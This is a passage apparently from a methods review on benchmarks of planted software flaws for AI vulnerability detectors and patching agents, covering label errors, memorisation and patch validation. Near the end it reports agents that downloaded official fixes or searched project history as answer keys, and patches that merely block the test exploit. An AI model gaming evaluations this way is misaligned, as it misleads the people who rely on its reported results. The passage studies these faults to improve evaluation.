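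The large rise in false alarms supports this conclusion, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The rewriting also deliberately obscured some security-relevant features, which would make genuine analysis harder. Every detector had access to the original in some form. Testing a detector without that access before and after the rewriting would have shown how much of the fall came from the code being harder to analyze.

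### Renaming and reformatting

The builder should run an automatic formatter on both halves of every pair. This gives all the code the same spacing and line breaks, which removes one source of clues with almost no effort. Comments need more care, because deleting all of them makes the code less natural. The builder can instead restore the host's own comments and delete only those that the injecting model added.

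Renaming is a useful test because it leaves the flaw intact. Huang and colleagues made seven altered copies of each test function, for example by renaming its parameters, inserting code that never runs, or adding irrelevant comments. Models they had trained without written reasoning became less accurate on the altered copies. If a detector changes its answer after such an edit, at least one of its two answers is wrong, whatever the label.

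A model can do worse on renamed code for more than one reason. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) asked five models to write exploits for five public security exercises, then replaced the names of variables and functions with labels such as `var1` and `function1`. Some models may have succeeded on two of the original exercises, but none succeeded on any of the renamed ones. Jin and colleagues could not tell whether the models had remembered published solutions or had needed meaningful names to understand the program.

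A builder can reduce this ambiguity by choosing different but equally informative names, such as `period` for `year`. If performance falls with these names too, memory or an accidental clue in the old names becomes a more likely explanation. The builder should then check that the exploit still works with the new names and publish the renamed version.

### Public originals and private hosts

A model that remembers a popular host program from its training doesn't need to be given the original. Most studies of contamination examine a different kind, in which the model remembers a published vulnerability and its fix.

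The usual test for published flaws compares those from before a model's training cutoff with those from after it. *JavaVulBench* (2026) has an automatic audit that splits its test items this way for each model. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, used 834 samples from the Linux kernel and found that possible exposure during training gave the models no measurable advantage. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports no significant difference in reasoning errors on flaws published after the models' training. These results are reassuring about memorised flaws, but they don't measure whether a model can spot an edit to a host program it remembers.

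*RealVuln* (2026) includes 120 safe pieces of code from the same 26 public projects as its vulnerable ones, so memorizing that a file has a vulnerability isn't enough to identify which part to flag. But a model that has memorized the exact original line would still have an advantage if somebody planted a flaw there.

To test whether a model remembers the host program, the builder can plant the same kinds of flaw in public programs and in private or newly written ones. Suppose the model finds 80% of the flaws in the public hosts and 60% in the private ones. The private programs may be harder, so the builder should also run a static analyser on both sets. An analyser doesn't remember programs from training, so if it does equally well on both, memory becomes a more likely explanation for the model's 20-point gap. The builder can test memory more directly by blanking out the edited line and asking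 the model to restore the original. If the model reproduces the exact text far more often for public hosts than for comparable private ones, it probably remembers the public ones.

If these tests suggest that models are relying on memory, the builder should base the main score on the private hosts. New hosts written for a benchmark tend to be small, though, and those written by a language model may have an artificial style throughout. They also stop protecting against memorization by later models once the benchmark is public. The builder should therefore keep some items unpublished and record when each host and item first appeared, so later users can compare those dates with a model's training cutoff.

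## How injection quality changes what a benchmark score means

A few bad items affect every tool's score equally only if every tool responds to them in the same way. Validation is slow, and a benchmark builder who believes the effect is equal may skip some of it.

### How invalid items can reverse a ranking

In GraftyVul, 29.6% of the samples that passed every automated check were invalid. Suppose a builder published such a set without human review and used it to compare two hypothetical detectors. A careful detector flags 80% of the genuine flaws and 10% of the fake ones. A pattern matcher flags 60% of the genuine flaws but 95% of the fakes, because they look like flaws. Every item is labeled "vulnerable", so the benchmark counts every flag as correct.

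If *e* is the share of invalid items, *r* the share of genuine flaws that a detector flags and *f* the share of fakes that it flags, its score is

(1 − *e*)*r* + *ef*.

| Detector | Genuine flaws flagged | Fake flaws flagged | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful detector | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pattern matcher | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The worse tool scores 11 points higher than the careful detector and the same as a perfect detector. On this benchmark, a detector can score above 70.4% only by flagging code that isn't vulnerable.

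In this example, the ranking reverses once more than 19% of the items are invalid. Fewer are enough if the detectors find more similar shares of the genuine flaws. If the pattern matcher found 76% of them, it would take the lead once more than 4.5% of the items were invalid, which is less than the 8% that reviewers rejected in BenchVul. If both detectors flagged the fakes equally often, the ranking would never change, but the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 14.

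Adding the unmodified host programs as safe items may not help, because they contain nothing that would set off the pattern matcher. It is more useful to keep the candidates that reviewers have confirmed as invalid and run every tool on them, which measures *f*. With an estimate of *e* from a hand-checked sample, the builder can then recover the detection rate on genuine flaws:

*r* = (score − *ef*) / (1 − *e*).

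For the pattern matcher, this gives (0.704 − 0.296 × 0.95) / 0.704 = 0.60. The correction assumes that the invalid items still in the benchmark resemble the ones reviewers caught, which may not be true.

### Selecting difficult items

Removing the items that current models answer easily, as AWS did, raises the share of wrong labels among the items that remain, and the effect grows as models improve. A better model makes fewer real mistakes but disagrees with the wrong labels at least as often.

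A benchmark might have 1,000 items, each labeled vulnerable or safe, with 20 wrong labels (2%). If the builder keeps only the items where a model's answer differs from the label, and the model is right 95% of the time, 68 items remain and 19 of them (28%) are mislabeled. The table compares this with weaker and stronger models.

| Model's true accuracy | Correctly labelled items kept | Mislabelled items kept | Share mislabelled |
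|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 196 | 16 | 8% |
| 90% | 98 | 18 | 16% |
| 95% | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

When a model's error rate has fallen to that of the labels, here 2%, half of its apparent failures are labelling errors. Below that rate, worse models can score higher on the remaining apparent failures. The model with 99% accuracy appears to fail 30 items, but about 20 of them are mislabelled, so a perfect detector would score about 33% on those items, while random guessing would score 50%.

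An audit of the original 1,000 items would correctly find a 2% error rate but would not reveal the 28% error rate among the 68 selected items. The builder therefore has to audit the labels again after selection, which takes fairly little work because a person can reread all 68.

A builder can also choose difficult items by a property of the program instead of by a model's failures. For the 213 C and C++ repair tasks in *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept only flaws whose official fix lay outside every function named in the crash report, so a repair system can't find the right place just by following the report. A code change unrelated to the flaw can also meet this rule, so they read the reference patch for every task and discarded the tasks where it missed the root cause.

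Of the 213 tasks, 67 went unsolved by all 11 systems that Shen and colleagues tested. Any remaining faults in the reference patches or the grading would be concentrated among such tasks. Reassuringly, when they read 18 patches by OpenAI's coding agent Codex that had failed only because the program's output was wrong, all 18 were bad.

### Planted flaws compared with natural ones

Tools can rank differently on a benchmark than on natural flaws, even when every benchmark item is valid. Few studies have compared planted and natural flaws directly, and the largest of them tested fuzzers on flaws planted by fixed rules.

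Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs. They took 16 of these from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest that mostly uses LAVA's flaws. Three of the host programs also contained natural flaws with published descriptions, which allows a comparison within the same software:

| Program | Planted flaws found | Natural flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| file (three modified versions) | 307 of 308 | 0 of 4 |
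| SQLite | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |

Part of the difference may be that the natural flaws had survived whatever testing the programs' developers did before release, while nobody had tested the programs for the planted ones. LAVA's developers had made some of the newer flaws harder to trigger. Three values from the input might have to satisfy an equation such as (*x* + 2)(*y* + 3)(*z* + 1) = *C*, where a single value had been enough before. The fuzzers still found the planted flaws much more easily than the natural ones.

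One of the 16 programs, an image decoder, had 97 flaws planted at the edge of the code that earlier test runs had reached. None had been validated with an input that triggers it. The fuzzers found one flaw. The other 96 may be very well hidden or impossible to trigger, so the result is almost no help in judging the fuzzers.

*An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared what it takes to trigger 2,669 artificial memory-corruption flaws and 80 published ones. The artificial flaws came from LAVA's own benchmark, Rode0day, and a set that security experts wrote for an earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. The expert-written flaws were closer to the real ones than LAVA's were on two measures. The first was the type of fixed value that an input often has to match before it reaches the flaw. In LAVA's benchmark, 92% of these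 values were 32-bit integers, compared with 21.5% in the expert-written programs and 17% in the real ones, where single characters were the most common type. The second was how often the program transformed the input on the way to the flaw, for instance by converting text to a number. Real programs did this in 61.8% of cases and expert-written ones in 40%, whereas LAVA usually compares direct copies of the input.

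Such differences can affect rankings. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which the fuzzer Angora found almost all of LAVA's flaws, more than the older fuzzer AFL did. But AFL found some published vulnerabilities that Angora missed in the same amount of time.

The results of these older studies may not apply to language models. A magic number, for example, hinders a program that guesses inputs but not a model that reads the code.

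#### Java flaws and their artificial variants

A more recent comparison suggests that planted flaws can also be harder than natural ones. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, asked 14 older language models to patch 15 published Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants of them. A small code model created the variants by altering the repaired version of each program. The researchers used only the alterations that made the same security tests fail with the same error messages as the original vulnerability, about 4% of them. For one vulnerability, the official fix checks a finished web address for `..`, which an attacker could use to leave the permitted folder. The variant checks the name of a parameter instead, so it never examines the attacker's text.

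Each model was given only the vulnerable function and one attempt to repair it. Of the 15 real flaws, 8 (53%) were repaired by at least one model, compared with only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Garg and Degiovanni conclude that the models don't generalise well beyond vulnerability patterns they have seen before.

The 41 variants are not independent, however, because 28 of them derive from four flaws. For three of these flaws, no model repaired the original or any of the 23 variants. Without these three families, the models together repaired 8 of 12 real flaws (67%) and 10 of 18 artificial ones (56%). Most of the gap in repair rates therefore comes from counting a few difficult flaws many times.

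Individual models still did worse on the artificial variants. With the same three families excluded, GPT-4 repaired 6 of 12 real flaws and 3 of 18 artificial ones. The models may have memorized the official fixes for the real flaws, which were public. For one encryption flaw, all 14 models produced the same two-line change as the official patch. But the variants may also be harder to spot, because a check that looks at the wrong value resembles a working check.

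One of the real flaws, which involved the graphics library Batik, was a poor item for this task. Its test worked, but the models could not have fixed the flaw by rewriting the function, because a full repair also needed a library upgrade in a build file they never saw.

#### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. According to Shen and colleagues, security experts wrote 63 flaws by hand for the competition, 40 in C and 23 in Java, so that models could not have memorised the fixes.

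The systems also found natural flaws in the host programs. This is good evidence that their abilities extend beyond planted flaws, but their detection rate for natural flaws can't be calculated because nobody knows how many the programs contained. The natural flaws they found also can't be compared directly with the planted ones, since the two groups may differ in class, location and difficulty.

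Shen and colleagues later tested the three leading systems from the competition on PatchBench, whose flaws are natural ones moved into newer versions of the same software. Using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, two of these systems, Buttercup and RoboDuck, solved 42.7% and 29.6% of the tasks, while the general-purpose agent Codex solved 59.2%. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the specialised systems' rigid design, and they note that general-purpose agents now also do well on the competition's own hand-written flaws. Both kinds of flaw therefore support the same conclusion about general-purpose agents, although the comparison covers repair and not detection.

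### Why stopping the exploit doesn't prove a repair

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes how one of the competing teams reused the planted flaws to test ten agent configurations. A patch had to compile, pass the project's existing tests and stop the crash. If it failed, the agent received the error output and tried again. These checks are reasonable, but Shen and colleagues cite a study of patches from Team Atlanta's system and Anthropic's agent Claude Code, in which 16% to 38% of the patches that passed all automatic checks were still wrong.

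An exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, because one harmful input is enough. A correct repair must prevent the harm for every input and keep all legitimate uses working, and the exploit's failure on the repaired program is weak evidence of either.

In the invoice shop, for example, a repair system might add this check:

```python
if " OR " in request.args["year"]:
    abort(400)
```

The original exploit, `2026 OR 1=1`, now fails. But SQL keywords aren't case-sensitive, so `2026 or 1=1` still returns everyone's invoices. A patch that removed the invoice page would also stop the exploit.

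#### Three repairs in GraftyVul

Ram and colleagues used GraftyVul's samples to test Nullify's automatic repair tool. They hand-wrote extra tests for the planted features and described three kinds of failure.

The first sample was a C# page that listed the files in an export folder but let an attacker choose a path outside it. The tool's patch blocked such paths but also returned an empty list for the export folder itself. The exploit failed, as it should, and only a handwritten test showed that the page no longer worked.

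A Java page pasted a database table name from the request into an SQL command and returned that table's contents. The tool restricted requests to a list of permitted tables, which removed the SQL injection. But the list included the table of secrets and the page still required no login, so GraftyVul's exploit continued to work.

Ram and colleagues count this as an incomplete repair, which is fair if the task is to protect the secrets. But the exploit still worked after the SQL injection was removed, so it never depended on that flaw. The sample seems to contain two flaws, a SQL injection and a missing access check, and the exploit demonstrates the missing check. A benchmark builder who wants to grade repairs of the SQL injection needs another exploit for this item.

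In the remaining case, a TypeScript page ran any expression that the caller supplied. The tool replaced this with a short list of named operations, which made the page secure, but callers who sent ordinary expressions got an error, and a handmade test failed. Ram and colleagues acknowledge that any safe repair must restrict what callers can send. Running arbitrary expressions was the page's purpose, so no secure patch can pass a test that requires them. For such an item, the benchmark's builder has to specify which expressions must still work.

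The study shows that a benchmark needs to test both the planted feature and the exploit, since each kind of test caught a failure that the other would have missed. It covers only one tool and doesn't report how often each failure occurred.

#### How much the exploit test overstates success

PatchBench measures the effect on a larger scale. Shen and colleagues used fuzzers to generate variations of each exploit, typically several dozen, along with harmless inputs. A patch must block all the harmful inputs, produce the same output as a hand-checked reference patch on the harmless ones, and pass the project's tests.

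On average, the 11 systems stopped the original exploit in 83.1% of tasks but passed all the checks in only 45.3%. The exploit test alone therefore inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. It also changed the ranking:

| System | Original exploit stopped | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |

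OpenHands is an open-source agent that works with different models. GPT-5 scores almost as high as the best system and far above Gemini 3.5 Flash when judged by the exploit alone, but slightly below Gemini 3.5 Flash when judged by all the checks.

The most common fault was a check added at the point of the crash instead of at its cause. In one example from an earlier benchmark, the compiler for the programming language mruby sometimes arranged a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when another component read them. The agent's patch checked the arguments just before the point of the crash. The compiler still produced faulty code, so related functions could still crash, and some inputs produced wrong results without an error.

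Some bad patches pass even the stricter checks. Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that about 7% of those from Codex left the root cause partly unfixed.

An older set of Java flaws shows a similar gap. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, examined 319 patches written by language models and found that 24.8% were fully correct and 51.4% failed both the security and the functional tests. The remaining 23.8% passed one kind of test and failed the other.

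#### Tests written by the maintainers

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, graded models' patches with tests that the software's developers had written. They collected 112 natural bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. The developers had added or changed a test when they fixed each bug. To grade a patch, the researchers ran the exploit against it ten times, then ran the existing tests, then the ones the developers had added or changed.

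| Model | Crash stopped | Developers' tests passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

For Opus 4.7, 33 of 101 crash-stopping patches failed. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 42%, so "a third" is a fair summary for these projects. The existing tests caught little, since between 94.6% and 97.3% of all patches passed them.

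A bug in PHP shows what the new tests add. The function `range()` builds a list of numbers or letters between two values. It crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible patch reports an error unless both values are text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But PHP also allows a mix of numbers and text, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, and the patch rejects that. The developers' new test checks this case.

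A patch can fail the tests even if it removes the vulnerability, so the failure of a third of the patches doesn't mean that a third of the programs remained vulnerable. The PHP patch, for example, is secure but breaks a legitimate use. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, point out that developers' tests can also reflect where the developers located the cause and how they preferred to fix it. A good patch that takes another approach may therefore fail. Le and colleagues accept that the tests are imperfect and that some may be too narrow or incomplete.

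Faults in the test setup can also cause correct patches to be marked as failures. In one case, an agent correctly repaired a web framework and added a test to a file that the developers had also changed. The evaluation software could not combine the two changes, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run, which could easily change the ranking of systems that differ by a few points.

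A benchmark score also depends on what the agent receives. When Le and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.0 the exploit's source code for the Go bugs, the share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of its patches that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Seeing the exploit mainly helped the model pass the exploit test. A benchmark that gives the repair system an exploit should therefore grade the patch with other exploits that the system hasn't seen.

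#### Grading repairs of planted flaws

A planted flaw has no official fix, so there are no developers' tests for it. But the builder has the original program, which is a better reference than most mined flaws offer. A differential test can compare the repaired program with the original on ordinary requests. Some differences are acceptable, so the builder has to decide in advance which inputs must give identical results. In the invoice shop, for example, a repair that converts the year to an integer could acceptably report an error for the year `abc`, where the original would return an empty list. If the planted edit is a whole new feature, as in GraftyVul, the reference has to be a safe version of that feature.

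An agent can also use the original code as an answer key. In one of Le and colleagues' tests, an agent searched the web and downloaded the official fix. Another found an earlier, similar fix in the project's stored history. For a flaw planted in a public program, an agent could download the original file and restore the missing line. The builder should therefore cut off network access and delete the project's history before the test.

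### The case for planted flaws and the objections

The strongest argument for planting vulnerabilities is that the builder knows exactly what changed and can test it. Without that testing, this advantage disappears, and a planted set can have more wrong labels than a carefully mined one.

Planting also lets a builder put the same flaw into a short program and a long one, or into Python and Java, and measure how much length or language affects detection. Natural flaws rarely come in such matched sets. The comparison is still useful if the flaws are somewhat artificial, as long as they are equally artificial in both versions.

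The third advantage is that agents are less likely to have memorised the fixes. Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches with the official ones on SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues' benchmark of published flaws, and found about 25% similar enough to classify as memorised. On PatchBench, where Shen and colleagues had moved the flaws into newer code and rewritten the surrounding lines, the share fell to almost zero.

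Some of the similarity on SEC-bench may not come from memorisation, because a missing bounds check has few sensible repairs. PatchBench also contains harder flaws whose causes lie far from the crash, so similarity would probably have fallen even without memorisation. The result is still a good reason to distrust scores on published flaws. However, the planted flaws are no longer new once the benchmark is public, and its builder then has to plant others.

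Critics object that planted flaws come from the wrong mix of classes. Language models succeed mostly with missing or faulty checks, as the smart-contract study found, and this can reverse a ranking even if every item is valid. Suppose that 80% of a benchmark consists of missing checks, compared with 40% of the flaws in the software that a buyer wants to protect:

| Detector | Missing checks found | Other flaws found | Score on the benchmark | Expected on the buyer's software |
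|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 54% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 72% |

The builder can answer this objection by publishing a score for each class, so that readers can apply their own weights. But weighting can't make up for a class the benchmark doesn't contain. Payment logic and reentrancy are examples from the smart-contract study, where the stronger model failed every time it tried to plant them.

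The other main objection is that planted flaws can differ in difficulty from natural ones. Planted flaws were too easy for fuzzers, and the Java variants were harder for some language models than the originals. A score of 70% on planted flaws therefore poorly predicts the share of natural flaws a tool will find. Even if a benchmark only has to rank tools correctly, the results for Angora and AFL suggest that benchmarks built from planted flaws don't always do so. The builder can test this by running the same tools on a small, carefully checked set of natural flaws and comparing the rankings.

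Natural benchmarks have a similar weakness. They contain only flaws that somebody has already found, and Bundt and colleagues warn that this may favour tools that resemble the ones that found them. By planting flaws, a benchmark builder can include ones that every existing method misses.

### Better detectors don't prove the labels correct

Developers of injectors often support their data by showing that training on it improves a detector. This shows that the data is useful for training, but not that the labels are correct. Ram and colleagues note that two such injectors, VulGen and VGX, provide only labels, with nothing to confirm each flaw.

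A detector can learn from training data with many wrong labels. Suppose every real SQL injection in a training set has an unprotected value in a query, and no safe program does. If 30% of the programs labelled vulnerable have no flaw and lack this pattern, the pattern still occurs in the other 70% and in none of the safe programs. A detector can easily learn this difference and will then find more naturally occurring injections. In a test set, the same errors would lower a perfect detector's measured recall from 100% to 70%.

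The detector may also improve for reasons unrelated to the flaws. Mined datasets contain few vulnerable programs, so extra examples can correct a model's tendency to label nearly everything safe, and more code from more projects may also help.

The errors do more damage if they follow a pattern. If the injecting model often pastes a constant into a query and labels it an injection, the detector will learn to flag constants. It will then score well on a test set from the same injector, because that set contains the same mistake. Le and colleagues describe a similar danger in repair, where patches that merely block an exploit become training examples and the next model learns to write more of them.

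To judge labels by training results, developers need a comparison. They could train one detector on all the candidates and another on an equal number that reviewers have confirmed, then test both on natural flaws. If the detector trained on confirmed data is clearly better, wrong labels probably weakened the other one. If the two perform equally well, the labels may be good, or the training may tolerate the errors. Developers can find out which only by checking a sample of the items.
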